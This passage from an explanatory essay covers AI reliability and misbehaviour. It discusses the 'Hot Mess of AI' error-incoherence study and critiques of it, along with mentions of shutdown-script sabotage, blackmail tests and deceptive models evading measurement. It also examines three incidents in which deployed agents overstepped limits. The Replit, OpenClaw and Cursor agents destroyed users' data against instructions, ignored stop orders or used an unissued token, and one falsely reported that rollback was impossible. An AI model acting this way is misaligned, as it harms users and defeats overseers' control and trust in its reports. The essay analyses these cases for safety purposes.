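The same reasoning would forbid trust in anything that people test. A bridge that has carried lorries for 30 years fits the rule "this bridge is sound", and also the rule "this bridge is sound until next Tuesday". A medicine that passed its trials might turn poisonous in March. Nobody lives by this standard, and probability theory shows why nobody has to. When two rules predict the test results, *D*, equally well, the results leave the odds between them where they were:

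P(*f* | *D*) / P(*g* | *D*) = P(*f*) / P(*g*)

The honest and treacherous rules fit the test results equally well, so if the treacherous rule was a thousand times less likely before testing, it is still a thousand times less likely afterwards. Arvan is right that the tests cannot rule out the treacherous rule, but he also says that if models were misaligned, people would probably find out only after the models had hidden it long enough to do harm. The fact that both rules fit the results does not show that this is probable.

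But the reply is weaker for language models than for bridges. Engineers dismiss the Tuesday rule because they understand steel, and nothing about steel would make it fail on a chosen day. Researchers understand much less about what happens inside a language model. They also have reason to suspect a rule like "behave well when this looks like a test", because training rewards whatever satisfies the grader, and Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% looks a lot like the effect of such a rule.

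But researchers can investigate this more plausible rule. A model following it would behave differently in tests it recognises and tests it does not, so a realistic honeypot can expose it. A model that waits until it has real power over humanity would show no such difference. Evidence about that rule would have to come from the model's internal workings, which could change how likely each rule is, as knowledge of steel does for rules about bridges. Arvan rejects this too, arguing that researchers can examine those workings in only a tiny sample of situations.

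He proposes treating AI as societies treat people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Those institutions operate without proof of what anyone will do next. To set a penalty that deters a model, people would have to predict the model's response, and they could base that prediction only on its past behaviour.

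## Experiments on whether AI errors are random or consistent

Models often behave differently when given the same task again, so a model's past behaviour may not predict its next response. A model asked the same question 30 times may give several different answers, and an agent may complete a job one day and fail an identical one the next.

This inconsistency supports a more serious version of the argument that AI failures are only errors. If a model's mistakes are random, they don't advance any consistent goal, and a system that rarely makes the same mistake twice seems unlikely to carry out a long plan against its owners.

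In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. The idea comes from a blog post by one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who noticed that fears about superintelligent AI usually assume it would be "supercoherent", with everything it did serving one aim. He pointed out that people are the cleverest animals, yet they are often inconsistent and self-defeating.

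### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high has bias. A scale that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it has variance. Statisticians split error into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error is the average squared distance between the results and the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and their own average. Hägele and colleagues run a model many times on the same question and work out what share of its error comes from variance. They call this share error-incoherence:

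error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a model has to write code that passes a single test. It scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it passes with probability *p*. The right answer is 1 and the model's average score is *p*, so:

error = 1 − *p*

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

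Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*. In this case, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that improves from 60% to 90% fails a quarter as often and its results vary less, yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Models that pass 10% and 90% of the time have equally variable results, but their error-incoherence is 0.1 and 0.9. Error-incoherence can therefore rise simply because a model has improved. It describes the kind of error that remains, not how much error there is or how much the model's results vary overall.

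### Thirty attempts at every question

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes whose weights anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general exam questions (MMLU). They also fixed real software bugs and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time, though the researchers chose that question because it was one of the most extreme.

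They also trained small models from scratch on the synthetic task of imitating a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. The task has exactly one goal, so the researchers could measure how far each model ended up from it.

Across all the tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers compared the shorter and longer halves of each model's attempts at the same science question. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. The researchers found the same pattern when they split the bug-fixing attempts by number of actions.

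A model's accuracy can stay level while its consistency falls. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tests repeatedly. In its short attempts, it always passes the same six and fails the other four, so someone relying on those attempts would know which four tests to worry about. In its long attempts, it passes each of the ten 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 60% either way, but its error-incoherence is 0 in the short attempts and 0.6 in the long ones.

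Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. In the synthetic task, too, the ability to aim for the right point improved faster with model size than the ability to move steadily towards it.

Averaging several answers to the same question made errors more consistent. It doesn't change the bias but divides the variance by the number of answers, and when the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell at about that rate. For the model with a 60% pass rate, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.024 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.13. Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning also made errors slightly more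 consistent in most cases. But an agent usually can't average its actions, such as sending an email, which it either does or doesn't do.

### Industrial accidents and misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Failures of this kind could still be disastrous.

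They also make an exception for errors that are consistent because training rewarded the wrong thing, rather than because the model failed to learn what was rewarded. The tasks they used had clear right answers, so this problem hardly arose. They worry that it would account for most of the remaining error as models improve, and they recommend more research on reward hacking.

The July attack on Hugging Face falls under this exception because OpenAI's training had rewarded earlier rule-breaking. Hundreds of agents pursued the same aim in the attack, which shows that AI failures are not always random, but Hägele and colleagues never claimed they were.

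### Objections to the measure

In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers used a logarithmic version of the measure, which distorts the results more than the version in the table. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by running invented answers through the researchers' own code. A model that chose the correct option 8 times out of 9 scored 1.000, the maximum incoherence, while one that chose the same wrong option 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. A model that spread its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, so by this measure it was more coherent than the model that was nearly always right.

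Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data on three families of models using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This is strong evidence against the idea that larger models are more erratic on hard multiple-choice questions. The apparent rise probably occurred mostly because error-incoherence rewards failure and penalises success.

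This objection applies less to the finding about longer reasoning, because accuracy was similar in the two halves being compared. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, raises a different objection to that finding. A short chain of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can end at almost any of them. If so, the scatter comes from the questions and not from a weakness in the model. This is a reasonable doubt about the cause, and the experiment can't resolve it. But a person who has to rely on a long attempt will find the answer equally hard to predict under either explanation.

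Much of the dispute has been about the word "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues at first used it without "error" in front. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM complained that readers would take it to mean an inability to pursue a plan. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would hardly ever go wrong but would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error comes from variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

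The researchers accepted part of this. In replies to RobertM, one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another apologised for a hurried blog post about the paper, which they then revised, but still called the result on task length "extremely robust".

They disagreed about deception. RobertM thinks the paper assumes that models don't hide their aims. The reply was that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its hidden aims, but RobertM is right that it could look harmless while being measured, as a model following Arvan's treacherous rule would. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little about hidden objectives, because it needs a known right answer.

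Jennifer Kinne, who works on research risk and compliance at Harvard, bases a wider objection on that limit. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026), she accepts that errors are more random on complex tasks but rejects the conclusion that organisations should concentrate on preventing accidents. She is more worried about a model whose answers drift steadily away from the truth while it keeps passing routine checks. That drift would count as bias if there were an answer key to measure it against, but a bank or hospital often has no key for the questions it most needs answered. Kinne founded a company that offers a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the problem, but her point about missing answer keys is sound.

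### Newer models and longer jobs

Newer models give consistent answers to short, clear questions. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to leave no room for ambiguity or indifference, either of which can make a sensible respondent's answers vary. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that shutting down took priority. The models in the first experiment may have resolved an unclear instruction in different ways.

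Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, each answered the 175 questions 20 times. One question asked what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. An AI judge grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

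Models that researchers had trained on a narrow set of bad examples were much less consistent. For one trained to write insecure code, the answers took the equivalent of about 2.4 equally common positions per question, compared with about 1.06 for the ordinary models. Asked about unintended goals, it once described a desire for "maximum power and influence" and another time said it wanted to make the world better. Safety researchers often use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI, but this inconsistency makes them poor stand-ins for a model with a settled bad aim.

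The ordinary models' consistent answers are only weak evidence of how they would act. In the experiments that followed AISI's test, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing its attack would harm a real person, but kept attacking.

Agents doing longer jobs look much less consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They scored how consistent each task's outcome was as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is again the pass rate, so an agent scores 1 if it always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. The models in the table with pass rates of 10% and 90% would both score 0.64, while the model that passes 60% of the time would score 0.04. This measure avoids treating improvement as incoherence.

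Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency was still low across all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. This last result seems to conflict with the finding that larger models give more consistent answers to multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question has only a few options, whereas an agent can handle a task in many ways, and a larger model may be capable of more of them. In the sceptics' favour, the newest models broke the airline's rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

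Longer tasks make the problem worse, though not in every kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) analysed 23,392 runs by ten open models. On software tasks, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on jobs that take a person five minutes or less to 0.44 on jobs that take two hours or more. On document processing, the score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The strongest models also had the highest rates of "meltdown", the paper's term for a sudden burst of disorganised tool use, at up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to these models trying more ambitious strategies.

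Long runs may also result from confusion rather than cause it. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines 914 failed attempts by coding agents to fix bugs. Confused thrashing accounted for 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest quarter. But a confused agent keeps trying things, which makes its run longer. The same doubt applies to the comparison between short and long attempts in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

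Agents' failures are not purely random. Khanal and colleagues cite an older result in which GPT-4o passed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt but had only a 25% chance of passing a task on all of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% pass rate and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing all eight would be about 2% (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). The gap means that GPT-4o consistently passed some tasks, consistently failed others, and had mixed results on the rest.

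### Erratic across runs, persistent within one

All these measures compare one run with another, but an agent goes rogue within a single run. In AISI's test, for example, Mythos 5 did nothing unauthorised in 34 of its 43 runs. Scoring a clean run as 1 and a bad run as 0, and treating the runs as repeats of a single test, gives a pass rate of 0.79. Error-incoherence is then also 0.79, which makes the misbehaviour look mostly random. Yet in one of the nine bad runs, the agent kept attacking the same software project for 34.5 hours.

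So an AI that behaves inconsistently between runs may still be very persistent within one. One commenter on RobertM's post argued that inconsistency can even be part of a good strategy. A poker player who always bluffed in the same situations would soon lose, so good players vary their play, which makes it look random from hand to hand even though they are always trying to win.

Some harmful actions seem to happen without much planning. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. Grok 4.20 did so in 36% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 33%. When both a threat and an opportunity were present, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved 55% of the time but showed full strategic reasoning in only 30% of its responses. At least some of its harmful actions therefore came with partial strategic reasoning or none, though an action such as blackmail can hurt the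 victim whether or not the model planned it.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post from March, proposes a way to tell such cases apart. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read long ago, fail to check something it could easily have checked, or understand the situation and do the harmful thing anyway. If repeating the instruction just before the decision fixes the behaviour, the agent had lost track of it. If giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information fixes the behaviour, it had failed to check. The post attributes any remaining cases to the model's values. It predicts that losing track of instructions will be the most common cause, but reports no results.

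The later experiments on Mythos 5 are close to those tests, and they suggest more than one kind of failure. A reminder about the task's limits lost much of its effect within three turns, which looks like the model losing track. But repeated clarifications that the maintainer was a real person did not stop the attack, and a lack of information can't explain that. Calling both failures "errors" would hide that a better harness might fix the first, while the second probably requires different training.

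### Long plans and single failures

Inconsistency makes some dangers less likely. Suppose a hidden plan has 20 stages, and the agent has a 90% chance of continuing with it at each one. If the stages are independent, the plan has about a 12% chance of reaching the end (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A plan with hundreds of such stages would have almost no chance. This is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could have kept a secret scheme going for months.

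The same arithmetic makes it hard to avoid every accident. If an agent has a 10% chance of doing something seriously wrong in each of 20 independent jobs, the chance of at least one such failure is about 88%. One bad action may be enough to destroy a database, whereas a long plan works only if nearly everything goes right.

The 12% figure also overstates the protection against long plans, because agents can correct their mistakes. Averaging a model's answers reduces their variance, and agents may get a similar effect by sharing notes and checking one another's work, as OpenAI's did in July. Newer models are also more consistent on their own, at least on some long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable than any model Hägele and colleagues tested, had an unbroken record on Zero Energy.

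Individual failures are still hard to predict. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 60 runs of a coding agent on tasks that it passed between 25% and 75% of the time. The researchers continued each run many times from different points to estimate where the chance of success had dropped. The median decisive step came 27% of the way through a run, but it came within the first five steps in nine runs and at the last step in another nine. In 24 of the 60 runs, the agent gave no explicit sign of failure after its first edit and usually submitted a fix that didn't work, so a supervisor waiting for an error message would have missed those failures.

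Unreliable agents are also harder to test. Fortune (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio as warning in July that models' unreliability and tendency to cut corners create new risks for cybersecurity and data protection, and undermine evaluation and oversight. When an agent behaves differently from run to run, one good test result is weak evidence of how it will do the next job, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a bad result. People who give such an agent access to something valuable therefore need limits that hold even when a run goes wrong unexpectedly, such as permissions that prevent it from deleting the only copy of a file.

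## Coding and email agents that destroyed their users' data

In three well-documented accidents, nothing stopped an agent from deleting data its user needed. A coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025. An email agent deleted messages in bulk from a Meta safety director's inbox in February 2026, and two months later another coding agent deleted the records of a company that serves car-rental firms. All three agents were released products doing office work, and nobody was testing their safety or had asked them to hack anything.

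All three deletions were plainly errors, so they are a good test of the argument that errors are nothing to worry about.

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. He was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. Nine days in, Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval. He had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr.

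During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text that the model was supposed to obey.

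Afterwards the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025). The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data himself. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that the agent had faked data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, NDTV reports. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from live ones. It also announced easier restoration, a mode in which the agent can only plan, and agent access to Replit's documentation. Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the live database and that the company keeps removed databases for seven days.

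### OpenClaw and the Meta inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems behave as people intend. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, on a small practice inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her real inbox, and Willison quotes her as adding "don't action until I tell you to".

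The real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the older text, a step called compaction. Yue says her instruction got lost in the process. The agent began binning mail in bulk, and a comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut the agent down.

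Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of emails. Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford spoke of an entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. It is unclear whether Yue restored any deleted emails, but she probably could have, because the commands moved mail to Gmail's bin, where messages stay for 30 days according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

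The agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and wrote "It won't happen again". It also saved a rule that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. If the harness reloads this rule each time, it may be less likely to be lost than an instruction in a long conversation, but the agent can still fail to follow it.

In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases that stop the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. The release notes do not name her, but the timing and wording suggest the change was a response to her case. The software checks for messages that contain only one of these phrases, so stopping the agent no longer depends on how the model interprets them. Yue had also typed "Stop don't do anything", which is not among the listed phrases and might still fail.

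### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found that a login credential did not match. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then destroyed the company's live data.

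The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had no credential for that, so it searched and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent then sent Railway one request, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it.

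When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also cited a rule in its instructions against running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

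The customer eventually got all its data back, according to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovery used them. The company's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them. Railway has now extended the delay to deletions requested by software and to the deletion of backups.

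Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that more limited ones existed, but conceded that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the job required. Crane was writing during a crisis and had contacted lawyers, and Railway wants to keep its customers. They agree that the agent found the token and sent the request without being told to.

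### What went wrong in each case

The agents' own explanations may not describe what caused their actions, because a language model asked why it did something produces new text from the conversation so far. Crane describes his agent's reply as a confession, and the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. These explanations are useful where other evidence supports them. Railway's account confirms that the PocketOS agent sent the request, but nothing confirms that the Replit agent panicked.

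The errors people worry about most in a tired office worker are slips, such as typing the wrong file name. None of these accidents was clearly a slip, because each agent's commands did what it had written them to do. The causes lay elsewhere:

| Agent | Instruction it did not follow | Wrong belief about the system | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A freeze, repeated many times | Possibly, after the empty queries | That rollback was impossible |
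| OpenClaw | To wait for approval, lost in compaction | None known | None known |
| Cursor at PocketOS | A rule against destructive commands | That the deletion would affect only staging | None known |

Compaction explains why the OpenClaw agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. The harness may not have passed Yue's messages to the model until the model finished its current work, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. The first problem could be fixed by changing the harness to deliver messages sooner, but the second would require training the model differently.

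Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the Replit agent, because Lemkin kept repeating the order. But SaaStr does not report how long before the deletion he last repeated it, and in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, a reminder became much less effective within three turns.

The agent's false report about rollback is the hardest error to classify. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also notes that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that documentation, the agent could easily have been mistaken rather than deceptive. In either case, a user who believed the report would have lost the data. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented the accident, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of it.

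The Replit and PocketOS agents clearly went rogue in the sense used here. The OpenClaw agent is a borderline case. It did something Yue had explicitly refused to allow, but the consequences were small if she could restore the messages from the bin. None of the agents set up a rogue deployment, and their users could still stop them.

The comparison to an ordinary faulty machine fits the compaction case fairly well, because compaction removed an instruction much as wear weakens a car's brakes. It fits the PocketOS case less well, because the agent met an obstacle, searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and used it.

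The attack on Hugging Face left open whether released products also do such things. These cases show that they do, since the users were ordinary customers and the developers had not removed any safeguards for a test. The cases are almost no help in estimating how often it happens, because people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their database than about one that worked normally, and nobody has published the number of comparable jobs that went well.

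### How small errors add up

An agent can be right nearly every time and still fail at long jobs. Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single failed step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

With a 99% chance of success at each step, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

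| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can do jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a small improvement in reliability per step can look like a sudden leap in what agents can do.

That calculation describes real agents poorly, though, partly because steps are not independent. Suppose nine jobs in ten go perfectly, but in the tenth something is broken and one step in ten fails. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but about 90% of 100-step jobs succeed, rather than the 37% expected if steps were independent. All the failures occur in jobs where something was already wrong, such as a credential that does not match. An agent's average record may therefore look excellent and still be a poor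 guide to what it does when it gets stuck.

Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs four out of five of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps end in a lasting failure, and it completes a 100-step job about 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in longer jobs as difficult for AI systems. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every one of its long runs on Zero Energy. Even if a run took only 500 steps, an agent with a 99% success rate per step and no ability to correct itself would have finished less than 1% of the time. So Astra must make far fewer errors per step or be good at recovering from them, and probably both.

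Self-correction can also cause harm. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes makes things worse, where a person who noticed it would stop and ask for help. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in an attempt to fix a problem. An agent that never attempted repairs would not have deleted it, but would also finish fewer jobs.

An agent's ability to recover from mistakes does not help when a mistake is irreversible. If just one step in 10,000 permanently destroyed something, a 100-step job would have about a 1% chance of doing so.

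### Whether clumsy systems are harmless

People who find these stories funny often conclude that an agent seems unlikely to outwit its owners if it loses track of its instructions while tidying an inbox. They are partly right, because errors make a long secret plan much harder to finish. This is consistent with the finding in early 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

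Krueger describes AI systems as "resisting shutdown" in an article that uses Yue's case as one of its main examples. Her agent ignored her messages, but nothing suggests that it tried to prevent her from ending its processes, and ending them worked. Krueger also dates the incident to two weeks before his article of 27 March, but it happened more than four weeks before, so the three incidents he places within three weeks were more spread out than he claims.

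But the argument fails for harm that needs no long plan. The PocketOS agent only had to find a token and send one request. Its carelessness caused the damage rather than preventing it. A more careful agent would have read Railway's documentation and learned what the deletion would affect.

A much less capable agent would also have done less damage, since it would probably have got stuck at the mismatched credential. The agent at PocketOS was skilled enough to get around that problem and write a valid request to a system it had not read about, but not careful enough to check what the request would delete. Agents may be most likely to cause accidents when their skill exceeds their caution in this way. If so, better models will not automatically cause fewer accidents, and may cause more for a while.

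Crane stresses that he was using Anthropic's flagship model, with explicit safety rules, because suppliers tend to tell customers in his position that they should have bought a better model. The model, Opus 4.6, is also one of a series of Claude models with perfect scores on the blackmail test, so an agent can do well on that test and still delete a database by guessing.

The harm a clumsy agent does depends largely on where people use it. Ahmed remarks that Yue's inbox may matter only to her, but that the same kind of failure in health care or defence would be more serious. The PocketOS case falls between these, since the people who lost a morning's bookings had never chosen to use an agent.

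### Access, speed and backups

Narrower access would have prevented all three accidents without any improvement in the models. Yue wanted suggestions, so her agent needed to read her mail but not delete it. With a read-only connection, it could not have deleted her mail even after losing her instruction. The Replit agent needed access only to a development database, and Crane's token needed permission only to manage web addresses. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the systems an agent connects to.

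A setting that only appears to restrict an agent is not enough to protect a user's data. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how its planning mode enforced restrictions. SaaStr welcomes Replit's planning mode but doubts that it is a true freeze.

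How fast an agent acts determines whether a person can step in. Yue had a few minutes but could not stop her agent from her phone. Crane's agent finished in nine seconds, before Crane knew that anything was happening. Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers enough time to notice that a database is gone. The delay is a minor inconvenience for honest users, since few people need a deletion to be final within two days.

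Backups make a deletion recoverable, provided that the agent cannot delete them too. PocketOS's recent backups disappeared with the database because Railway stored them in the same volume. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back, but by then its customers had already turned up for their cars. Users also need to know that a backup exists. Lemkin and Crane both believed for some time that their data was permanently lost.

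These measures leave a smaller risk. Replit's agent can still change the structure of a development database, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that might remove data and waits for approval. If a column was only renamed and the user doesn't confirm this, publishing deletes the data in it. The last safeguard is therefore the user reading the warning, and people who use an agent to avoid technical details may not read it closely.

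Abdelwahab is more confident, writing that Railway's newer connection for AI tools offers only a fixed set of actions, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This does limit what an agent can do through that connection, but by his own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing protections by using a token it had found to access an older route directly. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Masad had responded similarly nine months earlier.
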